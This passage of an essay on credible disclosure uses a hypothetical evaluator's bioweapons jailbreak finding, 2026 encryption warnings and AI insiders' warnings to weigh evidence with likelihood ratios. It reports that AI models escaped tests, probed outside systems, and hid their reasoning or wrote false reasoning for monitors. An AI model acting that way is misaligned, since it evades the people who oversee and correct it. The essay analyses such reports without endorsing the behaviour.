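Suppose the evaluator's contract includes the clause about the coordinator. The safety team has already heard the result informally. On day 0, with 21 days left, the evaluator sends the phrasing and all 50 transcripts to the engineers and the executive in charge of the release. The evaluator asks for an answer within two days. The executive replies that the date will not change.

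On day 2, the evaluator writes to the coordinator to report the danger, the test score and the release date, and asks for a delay until an outside tester has confirmed a fix. The letter leaves out the phrasing and names the executive who has the logs.

By day 9 an expert in biological weapons has visited the company and tried the phrasing five times. If the evaluator's 80% rate is right and the trials are independent, the expert has a 94% chance of getting correct help at least three times. If the true rate were only 5%, the chance would be about 0.1%. A short visit can therefore settle most of the dispute without circulating the transcripts. The expert should test the version the evaluator used and also vary the wording, because the company could block the exact phrasing before the visit and leave the weakness in place.

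If the expert finds almost nothing, the coordinator tells the evaluator why and closes the case. The false alarm has taken up a few days of a company engineer's time, and no attacker has heard of it. If the expert confirms the result, the coordinator asks the company to delay the release. The coordinator also advises other developers to check their models for the same kind of failure, and sends the phrasing only to those that cannot test properly without it.

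The company then has until day 14 to agree to a delay or to show that a repair works. If it does neither, the coordinator publishes a notice that someone reported a safety concern about the forthcoming model on day 0 and that the concern is unresolved. Legislators, customers and investors can press the company for an explanation. Publishing the notice is less dangerous before release than afterwards, because outsiders cannot yet use the model. It may still encourage some of them to look for the problem as soon as the model is released, which is a reason to leave out any mention of biology.

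Publicity may not stop a determined company from releasing an unrepaired model, and a coordinator without new powers could not block the release, because federal vetting of new models is voluntary. If the company went ahead on day 21, more publicity would mostly inform attackers. The coordinator would do better to press privately for restrictions on who can use the model, and to refer any breach of the company's published safety framework to California's attorney general.

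Without the clause, the evaluator would risk a lawsuit on day 2, since SB 53 protects only certain employees. Evaluators should therefore ask for the clause before they sign the contract, when the company still needs their help. An employee has less bargaining power, but a policy like OpenAI's already permits reports to authorities.

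## The encryption discoveries of 2026: backing a warning while withholding the method

An expert who repeats the evaluator's test can check whether the danger is real, but everyone else has to trust the expert. In 2026, three warnings about encryption gave outsiders very different reasons to believe them. Google withheld its method but published a cryptographic proof of what the method could do. Anthropic published its whole result, and outside cryptographers reviewed it. American security agencies offered little beyond their own assurances.

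All three warnings concerned public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which unlocks messages or signs payments. The system is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this for the two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built such a machine yet, but governments and companies are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

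### Google's estimate for cryptocurrencies

Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same elliptic curve to sign payments. In March, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported that a quantum computer could break a key on this curve with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made from hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

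The team, led by Google, estimated that the machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier work suggested. If it did half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect the money first.

Google's researchers had previously published their quantum circuits, the exact lists of operations for attacking encryption. This time they withheld the circuits because hostile users might one day run them. They still published the computing resources an attack would need, since people who overestimate them may wait too long to replace their encryption. Delaying publication by a few months, as with an ordinary software flaw, would not have solved the problem, because a cryptocurrency's users have to agree on new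 signatures before they can adopt them.

Withholding the circuits left the team facing the credibility dilemma. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported estimate can do damage. Anyone could invent a frightening estimate and profit when the price fell.

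### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know the colour of either ball.

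Google's proof concerned a computer program. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, illustrates the technique with a public program that reads two secret numbers, adds them and outputs 5. The proof shows that someone ran the program correctly and got 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit, and the public program tested the circuit and counted its qubits and gates.

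The program checked one step of Shor's method, the addition of two points on the elliptic curve, which accounts for most of the computation. It ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs. The researchers could not pick easy tests, because the program generated them from the circuit. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance of passing every test, or less than 1 in 10³⁹. The chance has to be that small because a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit, each producing a new set of tests, until one version passed.

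The full attack performs 28 of these additions. Each also needs 196,608 gates to look up stored values, and the attack as a whole needs 16 more qubits. For the version with fewer qubits, the number of gates is therefore

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81.1 million

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
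| Calculated for the full attack | 1,191 qubits, 81.1 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64.3 million gates |
| Limit that Google announced | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

The proof covers only the top row. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that a mistake in the rest of the attack would go unnoticed, and that the figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes that hardware will work as well at that scale as it does in today's small machines. The firm, which audits cryptographic software, also objected that outsiders can verify the claim Google chose to prove but cannot study the circuit for errors or improvements. It feared that less trustworthy companies would ask for the same deference.

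These are fair limits on what Google proved, and the step from one addition to 28 relies on methods that other researchers have published and can check. Symbolic Software still advised its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in new systems. Switching too late can permanently expose secrets, which is worse than the expense of switching too early. Judge Warren used a similar asymmetry to stop Morland's article in 1979, but switching to post-quantum cryptography doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

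### A false proof that passed the test

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that passed Google's check and appeared to beat both circuits. The proof listed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations instead of 17 million, and no Toffoli gates. The firm had found two flaws in the program that tested the circuits, not a better attack.

Every operation in a circuit file has a code number, and Google's program did not check that the number was valid. Certain invalid numbers made the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as both input and output, which let the forger reset the qubit to zero. Quantum gates must be reversible and this reset is not, so the forged circuit would not have run on a real quantum computer.

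Trail of Bits could have made the program report any number of gates. A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but a forger who claimed 1.9 million would have looked like a rival team making steady progress.

Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April with new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits accepted that the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. However, the flaws showed that a zero-knowledge proof still requires some trust. Readers no longer had to trust the physicists' account of their circuit, but they had to trust the testing program and the software that produced the proof.

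Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published the testing program with thorough instructions. A company that keeps a method secret should be equally open about how it tests its claims, and outsiders should give a new proof less weight until someone has seriously tried to forge one. Google's proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so it will stop being reliable once someone could forge it with a large quantum computer.

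### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, appear very hard. *Structured* lattices have extra patterns that make encryption more efficient but that an attacker may be able to exploit. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices.

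Anthropic published the attack in full, with proofs. A computer had verified every logical step, so readers could know that the theorem was true without trusting the company or its model. But the theorem describes how the computing resources needed for the attack grow as the lattices get larger, and people who use encryption want to know how much computing it would take to break the keys they have.

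For that, Anthropic went to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two structured-lattice standards of the US agency NIST.

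The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon, though not necessarily enough to threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

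An open paper helps both hostile and friendly researchers improve the attack. Publishing was still the better choice, because nobody could use the attack as it stood and organisations are still installing the systems it targets. The panel also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how hard they had tried. If a company publishes only successful attacks, users have to guess how secure other systems are.

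Openness did not prevent confusion. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported rumours that RSA had been broken, although the papers concerned a different kind of encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had to explain that the attack needed more resources than any realistic future computer would have.

### The discoveries that nobody would describe

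Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies did not name the companies, the encryption or the discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

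In that separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), which adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions. They may be compatible, though the agencies did not explain how. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today could still expose secrets that must be kept for decades.

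It was also unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the next day that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was both "new" and "valid". He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

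Whitehouse corrected a misunderstanding and put his agency's reputation behind the warning. But he did not say how the NCSC had concluded that the discovery was valid, so the public could not tell whether two agencies had tested it or one had trusted the other.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London listed three plausible explanations:

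- a new way to break existing encryption, perhaps on ordinary computers, which would be fairly serious if it were efficient;
- a cheaper attack for quantum computers, as Google had found in March;
- better quantum error correction, which would let a smaller machine do the same job.

He said nothing public made any of these more likely than the others, but all three were consistent with moving to post-quantum cryptography. Experts could therefore endorse the agencies' advice without knowing the reason for it, but they could not tell a hospital which of its systems to replace first, or whether messages already intercepted were at risk. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The agencies had withheld their evidence, however, so the lack of public evidence was not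 very reassuring.

Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies involved in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

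The remark about mathematics makes Postlethwaite's third explanation unlikely, since better error correction is an improvement in quantum computers, not a weakness in encryption. The other two explanations remain possible. The companies also observed that laboratories outside America are doing research. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third may too, and secrecy will protect people only if they change their systems in the meantime.

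Outsiders could judge the companies' concern partly by their actions. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years later. The move is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a press release. Eight technology companies had also backed the agencies' call, but Anthropic and OpenAI were two of them, and nobody said that the other six had seen the evidence. The NCSC kept its own end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems.

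| Warning | What stayed secret | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March | The circuits | The size of the main step in the attack | The testing software and the hardware assumptions |
| Anthropic's lattice papers, November | Nothing needed to follow the attack | Every step of the mathematics | The panel's estimate of the cost, until others repeat it |
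| Agencies and companies, December | The systems affected, the methods and the dates | Almost nothing | That the discoveries exist, and how serious they are |

A zero-knowledge proof would have helped the agencies only if they had been willing to say more. Such a proof hides how an attack works, but the prover must still state what the attack can do. To prove that an attack breaks a kind of encryption with a given amount of resources, the agencies would have had to name the encryption and the amount. Of the six levels of detail in a warning, they gave only the danger's existence, its rough size and the remedy.

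Withholding the algorithm's name may have been right, since publishing it would have shown every hostile cryptographer where to look. But it left Bitcoin's owners, for example, unable to tell whether the discoveries affected their signatures. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The agencies could have shown the findings to a few cryptographers with security clearances and let them publish a joint judgement of how urgent the danger was. CIRG did this for the lattice papers in only two weeks.

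### Hash commitments

A hash commitment takes much less work and lets people prove later what they knew earlier. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the file can quickly recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unpredictable file from the string or find a second file that gives the same string. Someone who publishes the string today and the file next year therefore proves that they had the file today.

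Anthropic used the technique in April for software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them. For some of the others, they published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, including an attack that bypassed a phone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They also acknowledged the technique's main limit, that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and wrote that the files "could be empty".

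Anthropic's (2026) public ledger of such commitments had 7,349 entries by 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew that they had patched 629. An entry at first shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows its severity, and the software's name is added when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. Otherwise, someone could commit to ten different guesses and later reveal only the one that came true.

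The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A reader can be sure only that Anthropic had the file by the time it published the hash, and needs a saved copy of the page to know when that was.

The joint statement of 5 December contained no hash. A hash would have revealed nothing about the weaknesses and would have let the companies show later what they knew that day. To show that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, they would have had to give an outsider a hash on the day of discovery.

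### What an individual insider can prove

The evaluator can also use a hash commitment, since it costs nothing. On the last day of testing, the evaluator could compute a hash of the 50 transcripts and give it to a lawyer. If the company later said that the evaluator had made up the results after a quarrel, the lawyer could confirm that the transcripts existed before the quarrel.

If the evaluator hashes a short sentence such as "the model gave correct help in 40 of 50 trials", there are only 51 possible scores, so anyone who guessed the wording could hash all 51 versions and find the match. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this. Someone also has to keep the exact file, because changing one character changes the hash. If taking a copy home would break the NDA, the company should have to preserve the original. The evaluator should give the hash to a lawyer or an official rather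 than post it online, where an evaluator's name beside an unexplained hash would draw attention to a secret.

A hash cannot prove that the transcripts are genuine, because the evaluator could have forged them before hashing them. The testing contract can address this by requiring both sides to record the same hash of the logs at the end of each day. Neither side could then change the logs without the other being able to prove it.

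In principle, the evaluator could prove the test score without revealing the phrasing that defeats the safeguards. A program could run the model on the secret requests and count the correct answers, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that it had done so. But the evaluator would need the model's weights, which the company holds. Google's proof had to account for billions of processor steps to test one part of an attack, and running a large AI model would take far more. Cryptography might prove what the model wrote, but an expert would still have to judge whether its answers about biological weapons were correct and dangerous.

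The evaluator's other complaint, that managers knew about the result and kept the release date, is not a mathematical claim. A digitally signed email could prove that someone sent the managers the score on a certain day, but not that the managers understood it or had no good reason to doubt it. To find out, someone has to read the surrounding records, question the people involved and hear the company's explanation.

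That person has to be an examiner whom both the public and the company have reason to trust. A bare endorsement gives the public little. Whitehouse, for example, vouched for the discovery but referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. An examiner of an AI company should be free to say which records they saw, which ones the company refused to show them, and whether the company could change their conclusions.

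The evaluator should therefore report the test score and the complaint about managers separately, so an official can act on the score while the examiner is still finding out what the managers knew.

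## Jacob Coxon and anonymous AI staff in 2026: warnings without shown evidence

Like most AI insiders who go public, Jacob Coxon had neither a cryptographic proof nor a trusted examiner to support his claims when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model. He wrote in a seven-post thread on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private.

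According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

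### What he gave up and what he left out

Coxon named no project, test result or decision that an official could investigate. According to The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which reprints an interview with TIME, no single breakthrough made him leave. He had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and the systems were not under control.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would do so later under pressure to race. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. These remarks seem to conflict with his statement on X that neither company was acting responsibly, but they are consistent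 if he thought that joining the race was irresponsible however carefully a company tested its models. His thread did not report that Anthropic had skipped safeguards.

In his interviews with TIME and Axios, Coxon did not say that confidentiality kept him from giving details. He presumably still owed both companies secrecy, and he may have known more than he said. But a simpler explanation for the lack of detail is that he had no hidden incident to report. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. His argument was a forecast based mostly on public facts.

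Coxon told Mills that he resigned after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. TechSpot dates his move to July, which would make his stay even shorter. Either way, he left with no shares in a company that was about to go public, and he argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating its valuation.

That is true of Anthropic, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he had not cut every financial tie to the industry. He could profit from frightening warnings if they made AI companies look powerful and valuable, or lose money if they led governments to restrict the industry. His remaining stake therefore does not show whether he stood to gain or lose from such warnings.

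### Colleagues agree, and critics ask for proof

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

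Coxon had made two claims, one about what AI developers believe and one about what AI may do. His colleagues' replies are excellent evidence for the first, because they are among those developers, but much weaker evidence for the second. The forecasts also differed. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years.

The Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. That month, President Trump called AI safety warnings a hoax. Coxon had anticipated the marketing charge in his thread. In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he insisted that his former colleagues were also sincere in asking for regulation.

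The marketing theory could explain why a company would boast of dangerous power. It explains less well why the company's head of alignment research would announce, shortly before a stock market flotation, that the company had no plan for controlling that power. A warning may also be true even if the company benefits from it.

A better criticism was that Coxon had given people nothing to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. Forlini quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting". Forlini also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had not revealed any non-public information about their practices.

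Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no remedy was less fair. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and he told TIME that companies should at least agree not to accelerate the use of AI to build better AI. But Forlini was right that a regulator reading the thread would not have known which records to request.

### 169 million views

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon attributed the difference to timing, since AI models had recently broken out of several companies' tests. The newsletter Interconnects likewise argued that fear attracts attention and that he had happened to post when the public was ready to be alarmed. It also helped that The Wall Street Journal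 published an exclusive interview with him shortly before the thread appeared. Some critics took the interview as a sign of a coordinated campaign, though someone giving an honest warning would also want an audience.

Lichtenberg explained why the size of the audience is poor evidence that the warning was true. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Leike and Sharma had fewer readers, but that did not make them less credible.

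### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates had spoken to Axios. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

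These sources described the danger more specifically than Coxon had. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Developers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version that would satisfy the people monitoring them. A regulator could investigate that claim by comparing what a model wrote with what it did, but Mills's readers had no way to check it because the report included no test results.

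The companies' replies gave the warnings some support. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Two months earlier, Lau and colleagues report, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Since that decision was already public, the new information was how widely staff shared the worry, which is difficult to judge without knowing who the sources were.

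Anonymity protects sources from dismissal, but it also hides their expertise, their motives and what they saw for themselves. A source described as "familiar with the internal debates" could be an engineer who ran the tests or a friend who only heard about them. A journalist can reduce this problem without naming anyone by saying how many sources worked at each company and how many saw the behaviour first-hand.

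### Lemoine's transcripts

Insiders who show their evidence may not be believed either. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, to support his claim that it was sentient, or able to feel. In the transcripts LaMDA described itself as a person, spoke of loneliness and said it was afraid of being turned off. Google put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the next month. It said its specialists had reviewed his concerns and found no support for them. Most outside experts also rejected his conclusion.

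They could read the same words Lemoine had read, but LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often talk about their feelings. A chatbot trained this way would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also asked leading questions. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said it did not. Lemoine said the chatbot had told the reporter what the reporter wanted to hear. The best objection to his own transcripts was that LaMDA might have done the same with him.

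His claim was about a machine's inner life, which is harder to test than whether a model helps people make weapons. But he failed for a reason that applies to any warning. Evidence persuades a careful listener only when it would be less likely to exist if the claim were false.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, which Young and colleagues used to weigh silence, also applies to warnings. The listener multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false.

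Lemoine's transcripts had a ratio close to 1, so they should have left most people's opinions about where they were.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company has built a seriously dangerous model. An employee then resigns and gives a warning without details. To find the likelihood ratio, imagine 100 companies that have built such a model and 100 that have not.

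- At the dangerous companies, a sincere employee gives a public warning in 40 cases. In 20 others, someone warns insincerely, to become famous or to make the company look powerful.
- At the safe companies, a sincere employee who has misjudged the evidence gives a warning in 20 cases, and an insincere one does so in another 20.

The listener therefore hears a warning from 60 of the dangerous companies and 40 of the safe ones. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the estimate rises only from 10% to 14%. The warning is weak evidence because worried employees give it whether they are right or wrong.

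Suppose the employee gives up valuable shares to speak, and assume, generously, that every sincere employee would do this and no insincere one would. The insincere warnings drop out, leaving warnings at 40 dangerous companies and 20 safe ones, so the combined ratio rises to 2 and the estimate to 18%. Even perfect proof of sincerity adds little, because honestly mistaken employees would give up their shares too.

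Two more kinds of evidence have a much larger effect. The first is agreement from a colleague who has examined different evidence, for example by running other tests. The second is a prediction that outsiders can check, for example that the company will have to report a particular kind of failure within three months. All the percentages are invented, and those in each row are conditional on the evidence in the rows above.

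| Evidence | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 10% |
| An employee gives a bare warning | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| The employee gives up shares to do so | 67% | 50% | 1.3 | 18% |
| A colleague with separate evidence agrees | 60% | 15% | 4 | 47% |
| A specific prediction comes true | 70% | 10% | 7 | 86% |

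If the prediction fails, the estimate falls from 47% to 23%, so the employee takes a risk by making it. A vaguer prediction is safer to make but is weaker evidence. For example, "there will be more incidents" might have a 90% chance of coming true at a dangerous company and an 80% chance at a safe one. If it comes true, the estimate rises only from 47% to 50%.

The evaluator's 50 transcripts would have a very high likelihood ratio, because a safe model would be very unlikely to produce them. But they contain the method, so the evaluator can't safely publish them. The evaluator can safely tell the public only that a tester is worried about a model, and that statement has a ratio not far above 1, however sincere or brave the evaluator is.

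Real listeners also start from different estimates. Someone who already thinks the danger is 50% likely would reach 60% after the bare warning, while someone who thinks it is 1% likely would reach only 1.5%. This may partly explain why the same thread seemed like confirmation to some readers and like nothing to others.

How often such warnings are mistaken matters a great deal, but nobody has good figures for it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was just months away from runaway self-improvement. That wrong forecast shows that people inside these companies can be sincere and badly mistaken, though it does not show that Coxon is wrong.

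### Several warners with one source

A colleague's agreement multiplies the odds by 4 only if it rests on separate evidence. If three colleagues back the employee after running three separate tests, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and the estimate rises from 18% to 93%. If all three have only read the same test report and believe it, the ratio is still 4 and the estimate is 47%, and thirty such colleagues would not raise it further.

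Hubinger, Marks and Benton fall between these cases. They have done their own research, but at the same company, where they can read many of the same internal results. Coxon told TIME that staff at Anthropic debated the risks openly. Such debate is good for safety work but makes colleagues' opinions less independent. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a company known for its caution. The three also chose to reply, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a survey of randomly chosen staff would be.

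Agreement from a competitor's staff is somewhat better evidence. After Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two of the company's safety staff said in a personal capacity that AI companies should slow down, according to paddo. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, so they were not copying Coxon. But Lichtenberg notes that they signed it after reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, so many of them may have been reacting to the same event.

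The number of sources in the November report has the same limitation. Two dozen sources would make a very strong case if they worked at rival companies and had each seen a model hide its reasoning. If they had only heard about a few tests from one another, they would add little to the testimony of the people who ran those tests. A large number does make it unlikely that one person invented the story.

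### Four ways to be believed without leaking

An insider can sometimes offer evidence with a higher likelihood ratio while keeping the dangerous part secret.

An employee could make a **specific but harmless claim**, such as that in August managers cut the time for testing a model from four weeks to one. An attacker would learn little from this, and a liar would be reluctant to say it because the company could use its records to disprove it. But the company can also deny the claim without releasing the records. If only six people knew about the change, the detail may identify the employee. The detail is probably still confidential under an NDA, and the company may have had a good reason to shorten the test, such as having automated it.

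An insider can give a regulator far more detail in a sworn account than would be safe in public. Lying under oath can be a crime, so the oath discourages invention, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In the worked example, it would add nothing once the employee had given up the shares. The main benefit is that an official can question the employee and ask the company for records. But the public learns nothing unless the official acts, and the law may not protect the employee. California's SB 53, for example, would probably not have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining rather than managing safety incidents.

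**An independent body could examine the evidence and announce its conclusion.** If it would confirm 90% of real dangers but only 5% of false ones, its confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 18. That would raise the estimate after a bare warning from 14% to 75%, more than any other method here, without anyone publishing a transcript.

But the ratio depends on how often the body is wrong, and a new body has no track record to judge by. It may also need the company's permission to see the evidence, or depend on the company for future work. Some of the necessary arrangements are starting to appear. Lau and colleagues report that Amodei promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and that California passed laws in early September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Embedded evaluators would help an insider only if staff are allowed to approach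 them in confidence and the evaluators are allowed to publish disagreements with the company.

**The insider could ask the company to publish a named document**, say the safety team's report of 14 August, without describing its contents. A refusal is some evidence that the report is damaging, but companies also refuse to publish harmless documents. If a company would refuse 90% of the time when the report shows a danger and 50% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and a refusal raises the estimated probability of danger from 14% to 23%. The company might also release a version with the important pages blacked out, and even a document's title can be confidential. The request works better when it comes from a legislator or regulator, who may be able to insist on seeing the original.

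### What the companies disclosed after Coxon's warning

Some of what Coxon said became easier to check over the following weeks.

| What Coxon said | What emerged later | What outsiders still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers sincerely fear extinction | Hubinger and Marks said so publicly, and Amodei largely agreed with Coxon | How many colleagues share the fear, and what executives say in private |
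| Companies are racing towards AI that improves itself | Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | How far competition has changed particular safety decisions |
| AI systems are not under control | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed more cases of models entering or probing outside systems | How the most powerful unreleased models behave |
| Progress is not slowing | An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis | How quickly AI is speeding up the research that produces its successors |
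| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Nothing that could settle it | The forecast itself |

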